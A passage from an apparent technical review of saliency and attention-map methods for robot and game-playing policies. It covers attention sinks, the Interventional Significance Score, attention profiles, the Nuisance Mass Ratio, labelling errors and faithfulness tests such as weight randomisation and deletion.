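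The choice of layer strongly affects the saliency map. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the early and final layers of a vision-language model focused on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while the middle layers' focus changed with it. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, recorded every attention head of π0.5 during four simulated runs and chose head 3 of layer 12 because it put the most attention on the object the robot was supposed to approach or place something on. This is a sensible way to find a head that tracks the target, but it selects for plausibility without testing whether the map is faithful to how the policy chooses its actions.

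Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, avoids choosing a layer. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $\mathbb{1}$ to account for information that each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{l=L}^{1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_l + \mathbb{1})$$

Rollout can give poor results. *AnswerMap* tested it on questions about text in images that a model had answered correctly, greying out the eighth of the image that each method scored highest. Greying out the region chosen by rollout changed 9.5% of the answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region. The best single layer of attention changed 19% and one-patch occlusion 49%, though occlusion had an advantage because it also works by greying out cells.

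Attention can also fail to reflect a real change in a robot policy. Zhao and colleagues altered how the later layers of π0.5 update their internal activity. Hiding the task object then changed the final layer's activity by 8.7%, compared with 5.6% before the alteration. The object's share of the gradient also rose, but its share of attention stayed almost the same.

### Attention sinks

Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is useful. Transformers often assign this weight to attention sinks, a few tokens that have little to do with the task.

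While debugging a policy based on π0.5, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that the same few cells received high attention in all three cameras, in every frame of every run. Twelve cells took 31.9% of all the attention on the images. The researchers traced this to unusually large values in the vectors that encode each patch's position. They added spare tokens to absorb the surplus attention and moved the large values into them. The maps then followed objects the robot was reaching for, such as a bag of popcorn. The researchers have no evidence that the change improved the robot's success rate.

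A simple check is to average the maps over many unrelated scenes and instructions. Cells that are bright in every map are suspect, although a fixed part of the robot could be bright in every image for a good reason.

Deleting the suspect tokens and rescaling the rest has less predictable effects in robot policies than in vision-language models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing the image sinks from vision-language models left their behaviour intact and made the maps informative again. In the robot policy in *RetoVLA* (2025), spare tokens like those Larchenko and colleagues added also drew a lot of attention, but replacing them with random noise significantly lowered the robot's success rate, so they held useful information.

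The amount of attention a token receives is a poor guide to its effect. Earlier researchers had described the first and last action tokens of such policies as sinks, but Zheng and colleagues found that in π0.5 these tokens received only slightly more attention than an even split would give them, and contributed more than the average action token. The token that marks the start of the input did look like a sink, yet cancelling its contribution, which should have made no difference, raised the success rate by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 6 in another.

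### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues designed their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) to measure the effect of image regions on a VLA's actions directly. It hides many patches at once, in random combinations. For one moment in a run, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original images and record the action $a^*$.
2. Draw $N$ random masks on a coarse 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell stays visible with probability $p$, and enlarge them to the size of the image.
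3. For each mask $m_k$, blend the original image $V$ with a blurred copy, so that the hidden cells are blurred: $\tilde V_k = V \odot m_k + V^{\text{blur}} \odot (1 - m_k)$.
4. Run the policy on each blended image and calculate the squared change in the action.
5. Give each pixel the average change over the masks that hid it:

$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(\tilde V_k) - a^*\rVert^2\,(1 - m_k)$$

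The denominator is the expected number of masks that hide a given pixel. To cover a whole run, the algorithm repeats the calculation at regular intervals and interpolates between the maps. The algorithm doesn't fix the starting noise, so anyone who applies it to a flow-matching policy should add a step that does.

The researchers used 100 masks and $p = 0.3$. In their algorithm, $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell, so each mask blurs about 70% of the image. But they call $p$ the "mask ratio" when comparing settings, which would suggest 30%, so anyone repeating the analysis should check the code. They chose the settings that changed the robot's action least, which may not be the ones that give the most accurate map. Their masks come from RISE, an earlier method that needs 4,000 to 8,000 passes per map according to *AnswerMap*, so 100 may be too few for a stable result. Computing the map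 twice with different masks would show how much of it is due to chance.

Irrelevant regions also get nonzero scores. If the masks change the action by 10 units on average, a patch of blank wall will score about 10, because the masks that hide it also hide other cells. This doesn't affect the ranking of regions, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed the score for, but it does affect a region's calculated share of the total. Subtracting the average change over all the masks removes this offset.

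Makowski and colleagues independently applied the method to four navigation models and extended it to instructions by deleting words or replacing them with their opposites. They compared the maps with regions that people had marked as important at 200 decision points. For the model CorrectNav, 66% of the highest-scoring 1% of pixels fell inside the marked regions, compared with 52% for Integrated Gradients. For another model, NaVILA, the figures were 48% and 47%. This comparison tests only how plausible the maps are, since the policy may have used something that people did not mark.

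### The comparison with attention scores

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with attention scores on 1,000 simulated runs of π0.5. They altered the nuisance regions of the images in three ways: adding a texture, warping the shapes, and blurring random blocks. For each method, they measured the correlation between the change in the map and the change in the robot's action. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention.

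The test favours ISS in several ways. ISS is an average of action changes, so an alteration that makes the policy more erratic is likely to change both the action and the map, whereas attention scores have no such built-in link. The block-blurring test also uses the same kind of mask and the same blur as ISS. The attention scores came from the last layer of the image encoder, which processes the pictures before the policy combines them with the instruction. The attention from the action tokens, which Park and colleagues used, would have been a stronger comparison.

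ISS also performed best on textures and warped shapes, which it does not use itself, so its lead is probably not just a product of the test. But the test only checks whether a map changes when the action does. Checking whether the bright regions are the ones that matter requires the faithfulness tests described later.

### When several actions are equally good

Zhang and colleagues justify the squared change in action with a result about normal distributions. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and hiding a region moves the mean to $\mu'$, then a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions is

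$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is proportional to the squared change. This only works if the policy has one preferred movement, with small variations around it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this was true of their tasks, and they acknowledge that the score can fail elsewhere.

Suppose a robot arm can safely pass a cup 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right. Blurring an irrelevant patch of wall might make the policy switch sides. The path would then shift by 20 cm, and the wall would get a very high saliency score even though the new path is just as good.

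Averaging over many noise samples can cause the opposite error. If half of the samples pass the cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through it. If the engineer hides the cup and the arm goes straight ahead, the average path stays the same, so the cup gets a saliency score of zero even though hiding it turned a safe movement into a collision.

Comparing the full sets of movements is safer, for example by counting how many pass the cup on each side and how many hit it. With 20 noise samples for each of 100 masks, this takes 2,000 runs of the policy, or about 100 seconds per map at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

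### What to put in place of a hidden region

Any method that hides a region must fill it with something. A grey square is the simplest choice, but Greydanus and colleagues object that it adds edges and colour that were not in the scene. Blurring adds less but also leaves more of the original information. A blurred red cup is still a red blob in the right place, which may be all the policy needs to find it, so the map may understate the cup's importance. Zhao and colleagues filled the region with the image's average colour. ISS is defined as replacing a patch's token with the average token from the training data, but the program blurs pixels, so the published maps estimate a slightly different quantity from the one defined.

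The choice between grey and blur made little difference in *AnswerMap*, where deleting the regions the method ranked highest changed 53.4% of correct answers with grey and 54.0% with blur. But those answers were to questions about still images, and a robot that needs an object's exact position may be more sensitive to the choice.

A bigger problem is that the policy may never have seen a grey or blurred patch in training, and may react to it because it is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by also hiding a background rectangle of similar area and the same number of scattered pixels. Hiding the task object changed the policy's internal activity 1.8 times as much as the more disruptive control did, so more than half of the apparent effect of hiding the object could come from hiding anything at all.

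Every map made by hiding regions needs controls like these, and ideally a second type of replacement. The most convincing replacement is one the robot could actually encounter, such as a different collar instead of a blurred one for the feeding arm. This also applies to other sensors. Setting a joint reading to zero would indicate a real pose that contradicts the camera image, so a reading from a similar moment in another run is less likely to produce an impossible combination.

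### Computing cost

Zhang and colleagues measured 0.079 seconds for a single inference and 5.18 seconds for a saliency map made with 100 masks. Their robot receives 20 commands a second, so it would carry out about 100 commands while one map was being computed.

| Method | Work for one map | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | None beyond the policy's normal pass | 0.8 ms extra |
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Not measured |
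| SmoothGrad with 20 copies | 20 forward and 20 backward passes | Not measured |
| ISS with 100 masks | 100 masked passes and one normal pass | 5.18 s |
| Hiding one patch at a time, three cameras with 256 patches each | 768 masked passes and one normal pass | About 40 s, at the ISS rate |

The 0.8-millisecond figure for attention comes from Park and colleagues, who used one attention head to identify the robot's target object for a collision-avoidance filter. That time is added to a pass that took 243 milliseconds on their system, but the robot needs that pass anyway. The two groups used different computers and set-ups, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the gap is far too large for those differences to matter.

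ISS is fast enough for work before release. Zhang and colleagues' policy runs once every 0.4 seconds, so a 30-second run contains 75 queries, and mapping them all would take about six and a half minutes. Mapping a thousand such runs would take four and a half days on one machine, or less if engineers map only the moments that matter, such as the last 10 cm of the spoon's approach.

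## Turning heatmaps into measurements of objects and sensors

An engineer can easily invent an explanation for a single heatmap. If the feeding arm's map is bright on the user's collar, the policy may be using the collar to find the mouth, or the collar may just have a sharp edge that this type of map always highlights. An engineer who searches hundreds of frames for a clear example will also tend to stop at one that fits what they already believed. Beylier and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of game-playing agents relied on interpreting a few frames from one agent by eye.

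Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency on each labelled object or sensor over many frames and compare the totals between agents. Another engineer can check a claim such as "retraining cut the collar's share of the saliency from 30% to 10%". Comparing agents on the same images also removes some bias, because if the collar's edge inflates its score, it should do so both before and after retraining. Any other fault in the maps carries over into the totals, so Beylier and colleagues also test whether the agents' behaviour differs as expected from the totals.

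### The hierarchical attention profile

Their measure is the hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile. Let $S_p(x)$ be the saliency of input $p$ in frame $x$, and let $P_o$ be the pixels or sensor readings that belong to object $o$. Over a set of frames $X$, the object's score is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{p \in P_o} S_p(x)$$

Dividing each score by the total for all the objects turns the scores into shares. The profile is hierarchical because a label can cover anything from vision as a whole to a single finger of the simulated arm.

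With relevance propagation, their main method, the calculation has two stages. They first find the neurons $k$ in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance. They then trace each of these neurons back to the input separately and weight its map by its relevance $R_k$:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

The profile was measured on the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in it had to come from the network. Frames were selected only if they showed every object and no two objects overlapped.

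Suppose the saliency map from the feeding arm's camera totals 100 units: 30 on the mouth, 20 on the spoon, 30 on the collar and 20 on everything else.

| Region | Share of image area | Share of saliency | Share with background left out | Saliency share ÷ area share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 4% | 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| Spoon | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Collar | 20% | 30% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Background | 66% | 20% | – | 0.3 |

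The mouth and the collar have equal shares, but the collar is five times as large. A map with the same score on every pixel would give the collar 20% and the mouth 4%. The last column corrects for size, so a value above 1 means the region receives more saliency than an even spread would give it. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on extending VLAs to new tasks, also reports attention as a ratio to an even spread. The corrected figure shows whether saliency is concentrated on the collar, but low scores over a large area can still add up to a large effect on the spoon, so a safety team needs the uncorrected share too.

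Beylier and colleagues saw the effect of size when they doubled the ball's size in a version of Pong. The ball's share rose substantially even in untrained networks, which had not learned to use the ball. The strength of this effect depends on the method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) measured what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels fell on the right object in maps of networks that answer questions about simple shapes. When the test excluded small objects, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while the score for relevance propagation barely changed (0.72 to 0.73).

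Size also matters when an engineer checks an object's share by hiding the object, so the test needs controls that hide a similar area. Zhao and colleagues used such controls in *See like a Robot* (2026). Hiding the 3D positions of the robot and the target object lowered a VLA's success rate, while moving the same mask elsewhere left it at 51.5% and hiding as many scattered pixels left it at 52.5%.

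A robot's safety team must also decide whether to count saliency that falls on the background. Beylier and colleagues normally left it out. When they included it for their Pong agents, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation each assigned more than 60% of the saliency to the background, and relevance propagation assigned less. Leaving out the background makes sense for comparing the paddle with the ball, but it would hide the reliance on walls and shadows that the team is looking for. The team should label these nuisance regions and include them in the total.

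The size of a plain gradient depends on the units of the sensor reading. It is 57 times larger for a joint angle in radians than for the same angle in degrees, so the engineer should first scale each reading by its normal range. Averaging saliency over frames can also mislead. If all the saliency falls on the collar in one frame of 50 and none does in the others, the collar's average share is only 2%, but that frame might be the one just before the spoon reaches the face. The engineer should therefore report the highest share in any frame alongside the average.

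### Bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues' first study covered four Atari games and four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, with ten agents per algorithm in each game. DQN and QR-DQN estimate the value of each move and learn from a replay buffer, a store of past play. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using recent play.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Early in training, before scores improved noticeably, every agent's attention moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. The algorithms then diverged, with DQN and QR-DQN agents ending with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

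The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, which makes no difference to how the game works, and measured the relative change in the average reward $r$:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

During training, $\Delta r$ approached $-1$ (almost complete failure) for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any agent.

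QR-DQN is the most useful comparison with A2C and PPO because all three scored about 400 in the normal game. Someone choosing between them by score would not have known that one depended on the bricks' colour. DQN scored only about 200, so its fragility might have been part of a generally weaker policy.

The algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't identify what caused the reliance on bricks. A follow-up experiment varied only the size of the replay buffer, from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps. Larger buffers raised the share of attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each average came from only three agents. Still, this is the paper's best evidence that the profile reflects something real about the agent, because one change to the training changed both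 attention and robustness.

Agents with 20% on the bricks were robust and agents with 60% were not, but these figures do not provide a safe limit. Nobody knows what would happen at 40%, or whether the same figures would apply to another game, let alone a robot.

The other three saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. But for A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, perhaps because its maps are noisier and saliency from the ball spilled onto the bricks. Someone who set a limit on brick saliency using relevance propagation and then measured with SmoothGrad could therefore reject a robust agent.

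### Rewards and ball choice in Pong

For the second study, the researchers built three versions of Pong. One had a single ball, and another added a second ball that earned no reward. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed, while the first ball still scored as in normal Pong.

Fifty agents were trained on each version. Most of the attention on the balls went to the first ball when the second was worthless, but the second received more than the first when hitting it earned points. The profiles of the two groups hardly overlapped, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

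The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.

The agents trained with the worthless ball are the most relevant to safety. They gave the ball some attention throughout training and still sometimes chased it in the trials. Similarly, if a robot's attention profile showed that it kept attending to an irrelevant object, an engineer would have reason to test whether the robot reaches for it.

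### Moving the buttons for a simulated arm

The third study used the simulated arm. In the car-parking task, attention to proprioception increased while the arm was learning to reach the joystick. Attention then shifted towards vision as the reward came to depend on where the car was.

In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the arm had to press the matching button within four seconds. The agents paid more attention to proprioception than to vision in this task. The buttons never moved, so the researchers suspected that the agents read the colour from the screen and then reached for a remembered position.

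To test this, the researchers trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. These agents put significantly more attention on the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed ones ($p = 0.009$, Cohen's $d = -1.31$). Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. This is a large effect, and the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction. The researchers call their test paired, but the figures match an unpaired test on two groups of ten, which is correct for agents trained separately. When they repeated the analysis with gradients, average attention to the buttons was again higher, but the difference did not reach their threshold of $p < 0.01$.

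The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average (standard deviation 12.0), compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons.

The result supports only the claim that the arrangement of the buttons during training affects how much the network's output depends on seeing them. This fits the idea that the agents with fixed buttons relied on memory. The result does not show that more attention to the buttons makes an agent better or more robust, since the agents with more attention had barely learned the task. Their higher share of attention might even be a sign of incomplete learning. A more direct test of reliance on memory would be to move the buttons for the successful agents and see whether the hand still goes to the old positions. A fair comparison of attention would also need agents that had mastered the moving buttons.

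A manufacturer of assistive devices could easily misread a profile like this. For example, a change in training could improve the profile by doubling the attention on the user's mouth, yet make the device more dangerous because the arm now misses the mouth half the time.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

Zhang and colleagues reduce the profile to a single number, the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR). They divide each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else, which is the nuisance region $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$. They then compute a map with ISS, take the set $H^{(k)}$ of highest-scoring locations, and count how many are in the nuisance region:

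$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{|H^{(k)}(X) \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H^{(k)}(X)|}\right]$$

If the brightest 10% of an image contains 1,000 pixels and 150 of them are on the wall, NMR@10 is 15%.

The paper is inconsistent about how to calculate the ratio. Its formal definition uses the locations that together hold the top $k$% of the saliency, but the appendix with the results describes selecting the highest-scoring pixels. Another appendix describes summing all the saliency in the nuisance region instead of counting locations.

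Counting the brightest patches and adding up all the saliency can give very different ratios. In a map of 100 patches, the ten brightest might have 5 units of saliency each, while the other 90 share 50 units equally. If two of the bright patches and 70 of the faint ones are on the wall, counting the top ten gives a ratio of 20%, but adding up all the saliency gives 49%. Counting is safer with ISS, which gives even irrelevant patches a nonzero score. Manufacturers should state the exact calculation they use.

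The division into regions also affects what the ratio can detect. Zhang and colleagues count surfaces such as tabletops as part of the task because the objects need something to rest on. A policy that depends on a tablecloth's pattern could therefore have a low NMR and still fail when someone changes the cloth.

### The correlation with task success

Zhang and colleagues compared NMR with the success rate of π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, including 18 the policy had trained on. They ran each task with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed, giving 205 data points from 5,125 runs. The correlation was −0.77, so tasks with more saliency in nuisance regions tended to have lower success rates. In a straight-line fit, NMR would account for about 59% of the variation in success rate.

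The researchers tried cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and the correlation was strongest, at −0.77, with the 10% cut-off. They report that it was somewhat weaker at the extremes but still clearly negative, so the choice of cut-off probably exaggerates the result only slightly. Testing a new set of tasks with the cut-off fixed in advance would show by how much.

Task difficulty is a more serious concern. The policy failed every trial of placing cups on a holder and putting a ring on a peg, and succeeded in every trial of pushing buttons. Tasks with small objects tend to need more precision and also leave more background in the image, which can raise NMR even if the policy uses the scene in the same way. Cause and effect may also be reversed, as with the correlation in *DTP*. The five seeds do little to resolve these problems. Most tasks had almost the same success rate with each seed,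 so the 205 points contain little more information than 41 would.

All the data also came from one policy, π0.5, so the correlation shows only that this policy did worse on tasks where its NMR was higher. A manufacturer normally has a fixed task and must choose between policies. Testing whether NMR can guide that choice would require training several policies, measuring their NMR on the same task, and checking whether the ratio predicts which ones fail when the background changes. Measuring NMR only in the early part of each run, before anything has gone wrong, would help to rule out the possibility that failure raises NMR.

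The measurement also depends on the camera. In a task where the robot closes a jar, Zhang and colleagues warped the shapes in the nuisance region and measured an NMR of 6% in the wrist camera but 56% in the front camera. The policy succeeded in 87% of ordinary trials of that task. A limit of 20%, for example, would pass or fail the same policy depending on the camera, so each camera needs its own limit.

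If the aim is only to predict failure, other signals may work better. Yang and Mokalla's *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* also studied π0.5 in simulation. Summaries of the model's attention weights helped to predict which runs would fail, but the strongest signal came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the direction of the next movement from the network's internal activity. The probe's confidence can indicate a likely failure, but it does not identify an object that the engineer could change.

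### What a physical robot lacks

A simulator can label every pixel with the object it belongs to, and both Beylier's and Zhang's groups relied on such labels. A physical robot has to get them from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in an image. *OGAM* (2026), for example, measures attention on objects over the course of a run, using one network to find the object from a text description and another, SAM 2, to outline it. Attention maps are coarser than outlines, so the method assigns each object a share of a patch's attention equal to the share of the patch it covers. If a patch has 10% of the attention and a cup covers 30% of the patch, the cup gets 3%.

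Segmentation models are bad at outlining robots. *Splatting Physical Scenes* (2025) found standard models unreliable on the two-armed robot ALOHA 2, because its plain-coloured arms blend into similar backgrounds and its small grippers change shape as they open and close. *Flow as Flow* (2026) prompted SAM 3 to outline the "end-effector" (the tool or hand at the end of the arm), but it outlined the arm instead. A model made for robots outlined the whole robot until the researchers trained it further on 300 labelled examples.

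Specialised training helps models outline robots much more accurately. In *RoboEngine* (2025), a specialised model scored 0.862 for overlap with the robot's true outline, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.629 for the general model EVF-SAM. But the gripper, which often matters most, remains difficult. In *RobotSeg* (2025), Mei, Huang and colleagues tested models on 105 robot videos, using a score out of 100 that combines overlap and boundary accuracy. Their own model scored 85.1 for whole robots but 76.0 for grippers, compared with 23.8 for EVF-SAM on grippers.

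For the robot's own body, an engineer can avoid some of these errors by using the joint angles and a 3D model of the arm to calculate where each part should appear in the image. *CoRA-VTLA* (2026) projected the point of contact into the camera image and measured the attention around it. Averaged over eight frames from physical-robot tasks such as stacking cups and inserting tubes, the share of attention in that region rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. The method trains the network to direct attention there, so the increase shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the robot's movements depend on the region. Projection also can't outline a user's face or a collar, because the robot has no joint angles for them.

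Beylier and colleagues could discard every frame with overlapping objects, but a robot's gripper has to overlap with whatever it picks up. On the feeding arm, the spoon may cover part of the mouth during the last 10 cm of the approach, so discarding frames with overlap would remove the ones that matter most. Engineers can instead assign each pixel to whichever object is in front and report these frames separately. The mouth's share will then fall as the spoon covers it, even if the policy hasn't changed, so engineers should only compare frames from the same stage of the approach.

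Object labels also can't capture relations such as distance or speed, as Beylier and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy depends on the gap between the spoon and the lips, the profile would only show some saliency on the spoon and some on the lips, because the gap is not an object.

Brightness is another example. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 simulated arms to point at targets or follow them, using different shades of grey for the target and the background. The arms coped best with new shades when the target stayed darker than the background, or stayed lighter, as it had been in training. In the pointing task, the agent trained with a black target on a black background had the highest success rate, but it failed after even small changes in brightness. A profile could show a reassuring share on the target in all these agents without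 revealing that they depended on how its brightness compared with the background's. To find that out, an engineer has to change the brightness of the target and of the background and run the task again.

### How labelling errors shift the numbers

Beylier and colleagues deliberately added errors to the labels in the car-parking task. With coarse labels, the profile changed most when they deleted an object from the labels, because each object held a large part of the total. With very fine labels, the profile was more sensitive to swapped names.

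NMR has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 brightest pixels are truly in the nuisance region, 300 are on the gripper, and 600 are on the arm and the task objects.

| Error in the masks | Bright pixels counted as nuisance | Measured NMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| Model misses 24% of the gripper's bright pixels | 172 | 17.2% |
| Model misses the gripper entirely | 400 | 40% |
| Gripper mask spreads over half of the bright nuisance pixels | 50 | 5% |
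| Gripper mask also covers the arm | 100 | 10% |

Every row uses the same policy and the same map. The error in the last row, which is like the one SAM 3 made, leaves NMR unchanged because the gripper and the arm both count as relevant, but it would badly distort an attention profile that listed them separately.

If the masks wrongly label a fraction $m$ of the relevant bright pixels as nuisance, and a fraction $f$ of the nuisance pixels as relevant, a true ratio $n$ becomes

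$$n_{\text{measured}} = m + (1 - m - f)\,n$$

If both mask error rates are 10%, a policy with a true ratio of 5% has a measured ratio of 14%, and one with a true ratio of 25% has a measured ratio of 30%. Mask errors alone would make the better policy fail a 10% limit, and they shrink the measured gap between the two policies from 20 points to 16.

An engineer can estimate $m$ and $f$ by outlining the objects by hand in a sample of frames, then solve the equation for $n$. The engineer has to measure the error rates on the bright pixels rather than the whole image, because segmentation models make many of their mistakes at the edges of objects, where saliency maps are often brightest. A mask that is 95% correct overall may therefore be wrong for a much larger share of the pixels that determine the ratio.

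## Testing whether the map shows what the policy uses

Correct object labels don't help if the saliency map is wrong. To find out whether a map shows what the policy uses or only looks plausible, the engineer has to change the network or the input and check that the map and the action respond as they should.

Researchers seldom tested whether saliency maps showed what game-playing agents used to make decisions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims went beyond describing where the agent focused and explained what it had learned. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

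A test with mirrored bricks cast doubt on the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map for the paper's own agent had a bright patch on the tunnel, which was consistent with the claim. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the pattern did not carry over to the tunnel's new position, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle as well.

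The paper recommends stating in each claim what is salient, what the agent has learned from it, and what behaviour follows. For the feeding arm, an engineer might claim that the collar is salient because the policy has learned to estimate the mouth's position from it, so the spoon will shift when the collar does.

Robotics papers still draw conclusions from how a map looks. *AimBot* (2025), which adds a visual cue to a robot's camera images, shows attention from one head in the first layer of a VLA. The attention is more focused on relevant objects with the cue. The paper concludes that the cue improves the model's spatial understanding, but the later layers may have made little use of that head's output.

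### Randomising the network's weights

The easiest test to run checks whether the map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer towards the input and recomputing the map after each step. A method passes if its map changes substantially. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

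Plain gradients passed the randomization test, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activity of a late layer by its gradient. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that involves no learning.

Integrated Gradients gave a less clear result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. An engineer who looked only at the strength of the colours would have missed this change.

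Passing the weight-randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map shows what the policy uses. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two random maps have nothing in common. Failing the test is also inconclusive unless every layer is randomised. If the early layers ignore the grass in a photograph, the grass should stay dark in the map even after the later layers are randomised. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on tests that hid parts of the image.

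*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of an image classifier barely changed the maps from its new SplitLRP method (similarity of about 0.99). Randomising the whole network would show whether those maps depend on what the early layers learned or only on the input image.

For a robot, the engineer must also randomise layers that can affect the map. In a single pass through the network, randomising only layers 13 and above cannot change an attention map from layer 12.

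### Agreement between methods

Next, the engineer can compute maps using methods with different weaknesses and compare how the maps rank the regions. The maps should agree with each other more than they agree with a map from an unrelated image. At least one method should change the input, since methods that rely on the same internal signals can share an error.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran this comparison on vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They hid each of 256 patches to measure how the answer changed, then correlated the result with the model's attention. For the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was −0.10, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. When they used only the size of the change and not its direction, attention, attention rollout and Integrated Gradients all had correlations of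 about −0.26 to −0.28. Even if those three methods had agreed with one another, that would not have shown that they identified the patches that affected the answer.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for attention to match. The engineer should therefore first check whether replacing the robot's whole camera image changes its action. If the action barely changes, there is little point in asking which part of the image matters.

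MedGemma's correlations also changed sign on a second set of X-rays, to about 0.06, so a result from one kitchen or group of users may not hold for another.

Maps can be repeatable without showing what the policy uses. Guo and colleagues trained five agents per Atari game from different random starting points, and the agents' maps had an average correlation of 0.92. This shows that the method and the training give stable results, but a method with a constant bias would also be stable.

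### Deleting and restoring parts of the input

A deletion test hides the regions that a map ranks highest and measures the effect on the output. For a robot, if $x^{(k)}$ is the input with the top $k$% hidden and $x^{(r)}$ is the input with a random region of the same size hidden, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_k = d\big(\pi(x),\pi(x^{(k)})\big) - \mathbb{E}_r\Big[d\big(\pi(x),\pi(x^{(r)})\big)\Big]$$

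where $d$ could be the distance that the spoon's planned path moves. The map passes if $\Delta_k$ is clearly above zero. The insertion test, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. With a faithful map, the original output should return quickly.

Attention maps sometimes pass a masking test by a wide margin. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a vision-language model that has a component for locating relevant parts of the image. Hiding the regions this component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

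An attention layer can pass a deletion test on one task and fail it on another. In *AnswerMap*, on questions about text in images, deleting the regions ranked highest by the best attention layer changed more answers than deleting random regions. On more general questions about scenes, deleting that layer's highest-ranked regions changed 3.0% of the answers, while deleting random regions changed 4.5%.

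The test may be too weak to detect anything, so it also needs a positive control, a case that should pass. Sadanandan and Behzadan used an X-ray classifier that had passed their other tests as the control. Its maps scored 0.690 on insertion, 0.024 above the 0.666 for random maps. The vision-language models' scores differed from random by no more than that. The classifier's lead was statistically significant, but it is so small that insertion is a poor way to separate good maps from bad ones on these images.

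If a map passes a deletion test, the highlighted region affects the policy's output. The dark regions may also affect it, and the test does not identify what information the policy uses from the bright ones. The measured effect could also come partly from the fill that replaces the deleted region, because it is unlike the policy's training data.

### Planted cues and the impossibility results

Engineers can check a map against a known answer by planting a cue during training. They could train some policies with a sticker on the bowl whose colour indicates which food the arm should pick up, and train control policies with stickers whose colour means nothing. They then swap the stickers to confirm that only the first group responds. Finally, someone who doesn't know which policy is which tries to sort them by their maps. Greydanus and colleagues used hint pixels in an early version of this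 test.

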